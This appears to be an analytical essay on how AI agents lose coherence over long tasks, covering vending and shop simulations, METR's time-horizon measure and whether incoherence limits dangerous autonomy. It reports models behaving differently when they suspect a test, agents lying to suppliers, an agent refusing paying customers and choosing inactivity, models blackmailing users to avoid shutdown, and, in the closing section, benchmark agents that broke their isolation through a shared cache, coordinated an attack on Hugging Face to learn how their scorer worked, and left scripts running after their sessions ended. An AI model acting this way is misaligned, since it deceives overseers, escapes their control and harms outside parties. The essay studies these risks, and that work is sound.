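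A run lasts 2,000 messages, or until the agent has failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which is its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. At each step, the model receives only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. To make up for this, the agent can save information in a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries, and a database that it searches by similarity.

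Each model had five runs. For comparison, one person who had never seen the task spent five hours on it through a chat interface. The table gives the results for that person and six of the nine models.

| Operator | Average net worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| One person | $844 | $844 | 100% |
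| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

The person got through only 67 simulated days, but Sonnet also earned more per day. In its best run, Sonnet tracked how fast each product sold and noticed that sales rose at weekends, a pattern the person had missed. Yet two of its five runs made no money, and in the worst it sold nothing. Every model had runs that collapsed. The person thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they played, but they played only once, so the test can't show how often people would go bankrupt.

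### A delivery that had not arrived

Most of the collapses began in the same way. When the agent ordered goods, it got an email with the expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it assumed the goods had arrived and told the second agent to stock the machine. The goods didn't arrive until later in the day, so the second agent reported an error. The first agent only had to wait for the email confirming the delivery, or check its stock again that evening, but it usually treated the error as a sign of some larger problem and tried to solve that instead.

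In Sonnet's shortest run, about 18 days, the agent also got the rules wrong and thought the business would fail after ten days without sales. It looked for an emergency contact, emailed executives who did not exist, and announced that it was closing the business. When the $2 fee kept appearing, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. The software prompted it to continue its mission, and it answered that "the business is dead", although by its own count it still had $476.

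Other models reacted differently to the same mistake. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its actions in prose instead of carrying them out, and kept doing so for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods arrived, and then threatened the supplier with legal action every day, shortening the deadline from 30 days to one second. Each message built on the mistakes before it, and errors also accumulate this way in other long tasks.

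Few runs recovered. In one that did, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed and did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. Then it reread an old email that the supplier had sent after the failed attempt to stock the machine. From that timing it correctly inferred that the goods had arrived, so it stocked the machine and made some sales.

### Whether memory was the cause

In their abstract, Backlund and Petersson suggest that the breakdowns "do not stem from memory limits". The best evidence for this is how the collapses began. Sonnet took 51 days on average to fill its window, and in its shortest run it was emailing executives by message 193. The delivery email was probably still in the window when the model misread it.

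Their statistical evidence is weaker. They compared the average day each model's window filled up with the average day the model stopped selling.

| Model | Day the window filled | Day sales stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 |
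| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 |

If agents collapsed soon after their context windows filled up, the two columns should rise and fall together. Their correlation is only 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, but it rises to 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro. That model's average and worst scores are identical, so its row may describe just one run.

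The higher figure isn't good evidence that memory was the cause, either. Both columns count simulated days, and a model that does little each day tends to reach a later date before its window fills and before anything goes wrong.

In any case, the timing could not rule out forgetting. Once the window is full, the software drops old text at every step, so the agent might lose an essential fact that day or fifty days later. In seven of the nine rows, sales stopped after the window had filled, which is when forgetting becomes possible. The table supports a narrower claim that Backlund and Petersson make in the body of the paper, that growing input length can't be the only explanation. Sonnet's input stopped growing on day 51, and its sales continued for another 51 days on average.

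Backlund and Petersson also gave GPT-4o mini context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with the larger ones. This is evidence against the agents simply needing larger windows, though it comes from one weak model whose runs varied a lot. Memory may still have mattered. Backlund and Petersson's explanation is that models generally perform worse with more text in the window. If so, the agent had trouble picking out what mattered, which is a failure of retrieval.

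Sonnet, the best agent, wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day but never retrieved one. It therefore succeeded without reading its notes, though writing them may have helped it reason. The human participant used the scratchpad to look up suppliers' addresses and account numbers. Sonnet's result doesn't show whether memory matters, because an agent that never reads its stored notes has no memory beyond its context window. To test that, Backlund and Petersson would have had to put the notes in the window automatically and see whether the agent did better.

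Another of their experiments points to a cause unrelated to memory. When they removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before. Without that pressure, it seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day instead of trying to make sales.

### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs replaced the test later in 2025 with *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent runs the machine for a full year unless it goes bankrupt. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The agent is told that only its final bank balance will count. Some suppliers now overcharge or switch the terms of a deal, and even reliable ones can go out of business. Deliveries can be late, and customers can demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders, which make the business easier to track. Because the business is also harder to run well, the score depends more on bargaining and planning than it did in the first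 test.

Vending-Bench 2 is still unusually long. According to a slide from a talk at AI Engineer (2026), a conference for software developers, it takes about 2,000 turns, compared with 10 to 175 for other well-known agent tests.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the record from $5,478 to $8,017. Andon Labs, quoted by Mowshowitz, said it had created the test when most models were terrible at long-term coherence and that "the best models don't struggle with this anymore". It said Opus 4.6 stood out for its negotiating and pricing.

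Later models have earned far more. The September scores in the table come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and the November scores from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Balance after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | $14,428 |
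| Claude Opus 5 | September | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | September | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | $9,628 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | $5,422 |

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, according to the research group Epoch AI. That would be a profit of $171 a day, compared with $41 for GPT-6 Astra. No published result shows that a person can reach $63,000, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

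Loss of coherence is probably a small part of it for the top models. Andon Labs finds that they use their tools at a steady rate and don't get worse over the year. They also get good prices by bargaining persistently or looking for better suppliers. Steady activity doesn't prove that an agent is pursuing its goal sensibly, but these agents don't abandon their machines as the 2025 models did. Coherence may still matter for lower-ranked models. Grok 4.3 ended the year with $35, less than a tenth of what it started with.

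Scores also depend on the market. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location, where they can undercut one another or trade. Across four games, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, about $3,900 less than when it had the location to itself. The other two models in those games, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, also earned less than they had alone. These declines presumably reflect competition rather than a loss of coherence.

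Small differences between models' scores mean little. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of online shopkeeping, notes that runs vary because a language model writes the suppliers' replies. Some agents also lie to suppliers to get better prices, so a high balance doesn't measure only business skill.

### An agent that suspected a test

Fable 5.2 ranked only twelfth in November, although it was one of the strongest models available. According to 新智元, it recognized that it was in a test and recalled details from the paper describing the test, including that each product has a reference price and a price elasticity. When a supplier went out of business, it suspected that this was staged. It also treated a customer's complaint as a test question and questioned whether its trading partners were real. These suspicions were reasonable, since Andon Labs says publicly that suppliers may fail and customers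 may complain.

Fable 5.2 placed small orders, so it didn't get wholesale discounts. It also bargained weakly and paid about 40% more for the same goods. Suppose a can of soda sells for $2.50 and a good negotiator buys it for $1.00. At $1.40, the profit on each can falls 27%, from $1.50 to $1.10, even if the agent remembers everything and restocks on time. The outlet adds that Fable 5.2's memory did not keep up, but gives no details. Andon Labs thinks reluctance to take risks explains only part of the result.

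Separate experiments show that Fable 5.2 can behave differently when it has reason to think it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. These results are tentative, and they concern cheating, which is very different from an inventory mistake such as ordering too little soda.

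Anthropic's own audits suggest the same of Mythos 5.2, which it released together with Fable 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how, or how much, these choices changed.

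Suspicion of being tested is unlikely to be the main limit on the Fable models' performance in the vending test. Fable 5.1 seems to be less sensitive to signs of a test, yet it earned only $5,422, a little over half as much as Fable 5.2. To measure the effect of suspicion, Andon Labs could run Fable 5.2 in a version of the test whose names, rules and products don't match anything it has read.

### A year of running an online shop

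In *MerchantBench*, Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) had agents and people run the same simulated shop, so their comparison doesn't depend on an estimate of what a person could earn. The shop starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a deposit of 1,000 yuan. It can offer up to 50 products at a time from a catalogue of 98,843. Demand is taken from a year of real sales on a Chinese wholesale site.

The shop holds no stock. When a customer orders something, the shop pays the supplier immediately but gets the customer's money only after delivery. Refunds and bad reviews can come many days after the agent chose the product, so the agent has to connect them with that earlier choice. The agent can act twice a day for 365 days.

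Shi and colleagues tested eight models, each in two kinds of agent software, ReAct and Hermes. ReAct is a simple loop with the shop's tools, including a document for notes. Hermes adds planning tools, a more elaborate memory, the ability to run code, and a way to save procedures for reuse. Three people with no experience of e-commerce also played, each completing the simulated year over five days.

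In the table, "lowest activity" is the share of the twice-daily turns on which the operator did anything during its least active 30 days. The fixed rules are a simple program that drops products when they aren't selling and uses the daily market report to replace them.

| Operator | Final assets, in yuan | Share of human average | Orders | Lowest activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 217,610 | 100% | 9,442 | 100% |
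| Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes | 59,460 | 27.3% | 1,929 | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Hermes | 52,930 | 24% | 3,251 | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with ReAct | 40,890 | 19% | 996 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with Hermes | 35,560 | 16% | 1,808 | 32% |
| Fixed rules | 24,480 | 11% | 1,605 | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max with ReAct | 20,660 | 9% | 925 | 11% |

Some agents failed to stay coherent. In one run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that the shop could not recover, and then did nothing on 355 of its remaining 523 turns. In another, Qwen3.7-Max wrongly recalled on day 282 that the year ended on day 285, and stopped filling empty places in the shop. It noticed the mistake only after day 285 had passed.

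But GPT-5.6 Sol with ReAct was almost as active as the people all year and still ended with less than a fifth of their assets. It kept a larger share of its sales as profit, 51% to their 35%, but people handled more than nine times as many orders. People also moved into more expensive goods as their cash grew. The products in their shops cost an average of 43 to 53 yuan in the first three months and 59 to 91 yuan in the last three, whereas several models hardly changed what they spent. An agent that sticks to cheap goods all year shows poor judgement or too much caution rather than inconsistency.

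Shi and colleagues would count much of this as a failure of coherence. They distinguish operational coherence, which means continuing to act and follow up, from strategic coherence, which means continuing to serve the long-term goal and changing a policy when the evidence goes against it. Strategic coherence includes most of what people call good judgement. Agents in 2026 still have a serious problem with it, though the best of them are mostly coherent in the narrower sense that Andon Labs seemed to have in mind in February.

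Notes sometimes made performance worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had gained nothing from its notes in 2025 because it never read them. Opus 4.8 did use its notes, but in one Hermes run they preserved a mistake. It had wrongly inferred that removing weak products would send more customers to the others. Products in this simulation don't compete for customers, so every removal lost sales. The belief stayed in its memory, and the shop shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322.

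Hermes raised final assets by 53% on average, and by 188% for Qwen3.7-Max. Better memory may have contributed, but Hermes also adds several other tools, so the comparison can't show how much. The human average is also uncertain because it comes from three people, who used a dashboard designed for them. The models are from mid-2026 or earlier, before GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

Shi and colleagues could have separated coherence from judgement by giving the shop to a fresh copy of the same model on day 200, with an accurate statement of the shop's stock and finances. If the fresh copy did much better, the long history would explain the original's poorer performance. If it made the same timid choices, the cause would be the model's judgement.

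Other researchers treat that judgement as a skill of its own. In CEO-Bench, an agent runs an invented software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. The Decoder's *only three ai models finished above starting capital* reports that only three models ended with more than they started with. It also reports that the researchers regard steering a company towards long-term goals as fundamentally different from doing individual tasks well.

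### Real businesses

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none had made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff regularly stepped in. The report attributes this to weak long-term planning, poor general judgement and a habit of pleasing customers at the expense of profit.

In the year-long simulations, inactivity looks like a gradual loss of coherence, but agents can also stop working within three days, long before a year's history has built up. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each received $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, they had earned nothing. Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of that time, one for more than 40 hours in a row.

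In December 2026, Andon Labs published a larger test of this kind, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench. Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each devised and started five real businesses, with $1,000 for each business. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, the agents had bank accounts, card payments, web hosting and email, but they could not send unsolicited messages and had to deliver every product within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money.

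| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent the least. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, asked for human help 21 times, and turned away paying customers because it interpreted the delivery rule too strictly. Andon Labs said Astra had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. That was correct by the test's scoring, but the strategy would be useless to anyone who wanted a business. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs thought Astra's conclusion owed more to pessimism than to data.

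Caution doesn't seem to be a fixed trait of a model. Fable 5.2 ordered cautiously in the vending simulation but advertised heavily with real money. GPT-6 Astra made more than $15,000 in the simulation, but a later version of it sold nothing here.

The test is too short to reveal much about coherence, and many businesses run by people would also lose money in their first three days. Fable's five businesses lost $1,013 in total because too few of the people who clicked on their Google advertisements, the source of all their sales, bought anything. Only 1.7% did, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $940 more, before the cost of filling the extra orders.

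## How errors accumulate over long tasks

An agent's bank balance after a simulated year reflects everything it did well or badly, so it is a poor measure of how the chance of failure grows with the length of a task. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this more directly by giving agents tasks that take people from a few seconds to many hours and estimating the length at which an agent fails half the time.

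### METR's time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR first pays professionals to do most of the tasks against the clock and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

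$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon $h$ is the value of $t$ at which $p$ is one half.

In March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons were doubling every seven months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and find that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These hours refer to how long the tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

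The trend is more certain than any single horizon. In a March analysis of its older tasks, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives to the curve lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. The human times are also noisy. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

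### What the measure leaves out

Two tasks that each take an expert eight hours count the same towards an agent's time horizon, even though agents might fail them for different reasons. An agent with a poor memory might fail to debug a complex system in which each new fault makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes. If the task instead requires an expert to spend most of the day looking for one difficult idea, an agent might fail because it reasons poorly.

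METR excludes work that is long only because it has many separate parts. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its long tasks therefore need some continuity, but the time horizon doesn't show how much of the human time went on keeping track of earlier work and how much on applying skill.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

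METR's human testers start each task with little background, as a new employee would. Someone who already knew the project would need less time. So the tasks hardly test the memory that people build up over months in one job.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks when the software around it is better. A horizon therefore describes a model and its software together.

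Finally, most of the tasks are well-specified problems in software, machine learning or cybersecurity that a computer can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a less well-specified task from the November update, in which models designed new tests of AI. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% reliability with data on work inside AI companies. The estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. Naam extrapolated the estimates from a general index of AI capability, which may account for some of the gap. Even so, the gap is a reason not to assume that a 27-hour horizon applies to ordinary office work.

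### A constant chance of failure

The simplest explanation for why long tasks are harder is that they offer more chances to fail. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing $n$ steps is $0.99^n$, which falls to one half at about 69 steps. Raising reliability by 0.9 percentage points, to 99.9% per step, moves that point to about 693 steps, ten times as many.

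Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's data. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, so its success rate on a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = 0.5^{t/h}$$

The horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

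The model also predicts how long a task can be if the agent must be more reliable. For a success rate of $p$, the length is $h \times \ln p / \ln 0.5$. The table applies this to a 27-hour horizon. The last column shows how long agents would take to reach each success rate on 27-hour tasks if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months.

| Required success rate | Longest task | Wait for 27-hour tasks |
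|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | None |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 6 months |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 10 months |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 34 months |

Ord's evidence was that a constant failure rate fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer adjustable parameter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% success horizon of 59 minutes. From that, a constant failure rate predicts an 80% success horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes.

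### Where the data depart from the model

The prediction was much worse for Claude Opus 4.6. Its horizon was 12 hours, which predicts 80% success on tasks of 3.9 hours, but METR's curve reached 80% at little more than one hour. Some of the gap comes from occasional failures on very easy tasks, which flatten the whole curve. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the horizon fell to 9 hours, which lowered the prediction to 2.9 hours, and the curve's 80% point rose to over 2 hours.

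Tasks of the same length also differ more in difficulty than the constant-risk model allows. If every minute of work carried the same risk, an agent would have roughly even odds on each task near its horizon, and would pass six attempts out of six only about 1.6% of the time. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many of its failures therefore came from something it consistently couldn't do rather than from an unlucky slip.

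People's success rates fall more slowly with task length than they would at a constant failure rate. Ord noted that METR's human testers succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. With a constant failure rate, they would succeed only 0.4% of the time at 12 hours. (Ord gives 6.25%, which comes from halving the success rate each time the length doubles, when it should be squared.) People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or the average may combine strong testers with weak ones.

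Ord has since changed his mind about agents as well. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes his 2026 conclusion that their failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". It also cites curves that Gus Hamilton fitted to METR's data. On those curves, doubling the length of a task with a 50% success rate lowers that rate to about 41% for people and 27% to 35% for leading models. A constant failure rate would lower it to 25%.

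If Hamilton's curves held for an agent with a 27-hour horizon, its 99% horizon would be 1 to 15 minutes. A failure rate that starts high and then declines makes short tasks riskier than in Ord's original model.

Zhao shows that we can't tell from curves like these whether an agent becomes more reliable during a task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. The agent's failure rate stays constant within each task. Yet across all tasks, it has a 72% chance of getting through the first hour and a 90% chance of getting through the fifth if it has survived the first four. The agent seems to improve because most of the tasks it survives for four hours are easy.

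Repeated attempts at the same task help to separate these explanations. Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data and found evidence of a rising failure rate for several leading models, and no clear evidence of a declining rate for any. But this inference assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task, and Zhao's experiments show that such assumptions can be false.

### Mistakes in carrying out a known plan

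In "The Illusion of Diminishing Returns", Sinha and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure execution separately from planning and knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, and told them at every turn which words to look up. The models only had to add the numbers to a running total. For example, if the total was 14 and the next word was worth −5, the new total was 9.

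Even models that almost always got the first turn right became less accurate as the task went on. Larger models stayed accurate much longer than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were nearly perfect on a single turn.

A longer context explained only part of the decline. The researchers edited the record of a model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes, then tested the model on a later turn. The model made more new mistakes when the record contained more old ones. The researchers marked each addition by whether it correctly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an error carried forward did not count as a new mistake.

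They called this self-conditioning. Language models learn to continue the text in front of them, and a record full of errors may lead them to produce more. Using a larger model didn't remove the effect, but having the model reason before each answer largely did. Since leading agents now reason this way, self-conditioning may be less of a problem for them than for ordinary chat models.

Even with reasoning, a model can be less reliable at some steps in a long task than in a short one. Zhao tested Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, on chains of arithmetic. At each step, the model had to multiply the previous value by a number from one list and add a number from another, so 3 might become 3 × 2 + 1 = 7. The model attempted each of 100 chains eight times as a 24-step task and eight times as a 48-step task that began with the same 24 steps.

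In the first experiment, the model got all of the first 24 steps right in 87% of the short attempts and 72% of the long ones. In a later one, it failed somewhere in steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% of attempts when the task ended there, but in 13.4% when the task continued to step 48. (Both figures count only attempts that were correct up to step 18.)

Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers, although these added only 144 tokens. The model may have had more trouble finding the right entry, or it may have made more errors because it also wrote more reasoning. Zhao's design can't separate these explanations. With a second small model, gpt-oss-20b, the gap between tasks of 48 and 96 steps was 31.5 percentage points, and the longer lists accounted for about half of it.

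Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24. Its failure rate fell to between 1.4% and 4.6% for each block of six steps, about the same as in an ordinary 24-step task. This fresh start required a correct intermediate value, which a real agent may not have.

### What error correction changes

Ord's model is easiest to justify if every mistake is fatal, but agents can often repair their mistakes. An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but repairs nine out of ten has an effective failure rate of 0.1% per step. It would have a 50% chance of completing a task of about 693 steps, instead of 69, not counting the steps it spends on repairs.

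The agent first has to notice that something is wrong. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information. A programming agent gets such information within seconds when a test fails. In the simulated online shop, it could take many days to arrive.

Checkable tasks therefore suit agents in two ways. The agent can often find its own mistakes while it works, and developers can train it by rewarding correct results. This is another reason to doubt that the 27-hour figure applies to work whose quality nobody can quickly judge.

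### Whether failures become less consistent

Hägele and colleagues (2026), in "The Hot Mess of AI", asked whether models fail in the same way each time. They ran models repeatedly on the same problems and divided the error into two parts. Bias is the error in the model's average result, and variance is the error from results that differ between attempts. They define incoherence as the share that comes from variance:

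$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has an incoherence of 0. If its wrong answers scatter evenly around the right one, its incoherence is close to 1.

The researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini on exam questions, programming tasks and safety tests. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their failures were. Larger models were usually more coherent than smaller ones on easy problems, but sometimes less coherent on hard ones.

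The difficulty of a problem doesn't fully explain why longer reasoning goes with more scattered answers, because incoherence also rose when a model reasoned for longer than usual on the same question. Long reasoning could still be a symptom of incoherence rather than a cause, since a model whose reasoning has gone wrong may continue because it hasn't reached an answer.

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so a more incoherent model is not necessarily less reliable. If a model's squared bias falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and its variance falls from 0.10 to 0.08, its total error drops by about two thirds, but its incoherence rises from 25% to 62%.

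The same formula gives quite a different result for GPT-5 near its time horizon. If the model always passes a third of the tasks, always fails a third and has mixed results on the rest, variance makes up at most 17% of its error. Pass-or-fail scores can hide inconsistency, though, because an agent can fail every attempt while making a different mistake each time. The result covers one model on tasks of similar length, so it doesn't contradict the finding that incoherence grows with longer reasoning.

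Averaging several attempts reduces variance, which works well for exam questions. It is harder when an agent's actions can't be undone, such as sending an email or paying a supplier.

### Which failures better memory could fix

If the failure rate is constant and perfect memory would prevent a share $m$ of failures, it would multiply the time horizon by $1/(1-m)$. Preventing a quarter of failures would extend a 27-hour horizon to 36 hours. Preventing half would extend it to 54 hours, which is one doubling, or about 3.6 months of progress at the recent rate. None of these studies measured $m$ for a leading agent.

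Memory could clearly prevent failures in which an agent loses information it once had, such as an instruction that disappeared from a summary. It might also help with the longer lists in Zhao's experiment. Software that showed the model only the two numbers it needed at each step would remove the need to search the list, and probably some of the extra reasoning.

An agent could partly avoid self-conditioning by continuing from a short, accurate summary of its progress instead of a record full of its mistakes. But something has to identify the mistakes first, or the summary will preserve them, as happened when Claude Opus 4.8 kept a false claim about its online shop in its notes.

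Better memory would do little for an agent that adds two visible numbers incorrectly. That agent needs more reliable execution or a way to check its work. Memory also can't supply a skill that the model lacks, and missing skills probably explain many of the tasks that GPT-5 failed every time. Better memory probably wouldn't have made the AI-designed tests useful to METR's staff either, because designing useful tests takes judgement about which questions matter.

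The answer is different when an agent fails because it doesn't know the project. An experienced employee remembers why the team abandoned an earlier design and which customer depends on an odd feature. An agent that kept such knowledge for months could avoid mistakes that general skill alone wouldn't prevent. METR's time horizon would barely reflect this improvement, because everyone who attempts its tasks starts as a newcomer.

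## How much coherence dangerous autonomy needs

An agent that loses the thread of a long task is less useful, and it may also be less dangerous. The argument for this has three premises:

1. An agent acting on its own can do serious harm only through a long project with many connected steps, such as earning money, renting computers and staying hidden for weeks.
2. A single agent has to keep those steps connected.
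3. Current agents lose track of their goals, facts and plans before they could finish.

If all three are true, poor long-horizon coherence is a safeguard, and developers weaken it whenever they improve an agent's memory.

In 2025, Backlund and Petersson called acquiring capital a necessity in many hypothetical scenarios where AI is dangerous, and they found that every model they tested eventually stopped making sales. They wanted a test that would give early warning and did not conclude that agents were safe. They also worried that developers would use the test to train agents that were better at making money. Chen and colleagues call the gap between what a model can do in one step and what an agent can reliably finish "the primary bottleneck" to lasting use of agents in the real world. They are writing about useful work, but a harmful project of the same length would face the same bottleneck.

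### Agents lose the thread less often

The premise about current agents has become outdated fastest. In early 2025, agents running a simulated vending machine gave up within months, but by September 2026 the best ones ran it steadily for a year.

By a rough calculation, this protection could shrink quickly. Suppose a harmful project would take a skilled person twelve weeks, or 480 working hours. An agent with a 27-hour time horizon and a constant chance of failure would complete it about once in 225,000 attempts. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the chance of success would reach 1% in about five months and 50% in about fifteen.

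An agent that fails 99 times in 100 is useless to an employer, but it could still be dangerous. If 300 copies each had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed 95% of the time. But real copies of a model tend to fail at the same things, and the first few failures might alert someone. The 27-hour figure also comes from tasks with checkable answers, where nobody was trying to stop the agent. A harmful project is therefore probably harder than the calculation suggests, but the direction of the trend is the same.

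The safeguard can also weaken without a new model. Better agent software could let someone complete longer projects with a model that its developer had tested and judged too incoherent to be dangerous.

### Harm that takes days or minutes

Some harms don't require a long project. Blackmail can take a single email, and changing one line can be enough to sabotage a program. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall experiments in which models would blackmail a user to avoid a shutdown, and they describe four newer failures by models acting as autonomous agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

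The first premise is more plausible for an agent that has to support itself. It would need income or free computing power every month and would have to recover from its own mistakes without help. So a lack of coherence may limit how long a rogue agent lasts more than how much damage it can do in its first few days.

### The Hugging Face message board

An incident in July 2026 tested the premise that one agent must hold a project together. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. It had meant to isolate them from one another, but some discovered that they could leave messages in a software cache they all used. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents. Between July 8 and 13, about 1,200 agents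 left more than 70,000 messages and files in the cache. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

The board let work continue beyond the life of any one agent. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger remaining budget. It asked for the founder's full notes, and the founder sent a file of its findings and unfinished projects. The new agent reasoned that it could skip a check the founder had already made. It later coordinated hundreds of agents. During its active periods, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen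 agents had received work that originated with it.

Agents also backed up their notes on the board, because their working environments sometimes reset without warning. Agents that had nearly used up their budgets ran experiments that would probably ruin their own scores but give the others information. A few left scripts that reported to the board after the agents' runs had ended. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

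The agents organised the board much as a person organises a retrieval structure. An agent that asked a question usually included a label for the reply, so it knew in advance what to look for. When the main list of messages grew too long, one agent created a mailbox under its own name and asked others to leave messages there. Another agent copied the idea because a mailbox would be shorter to read than the whole board. By the end of July 13, the agents had sent about 19,500 messages involving mailboxes. The first mailbox had stayed empty, though, because a shared cue is useless until other agents know about it.

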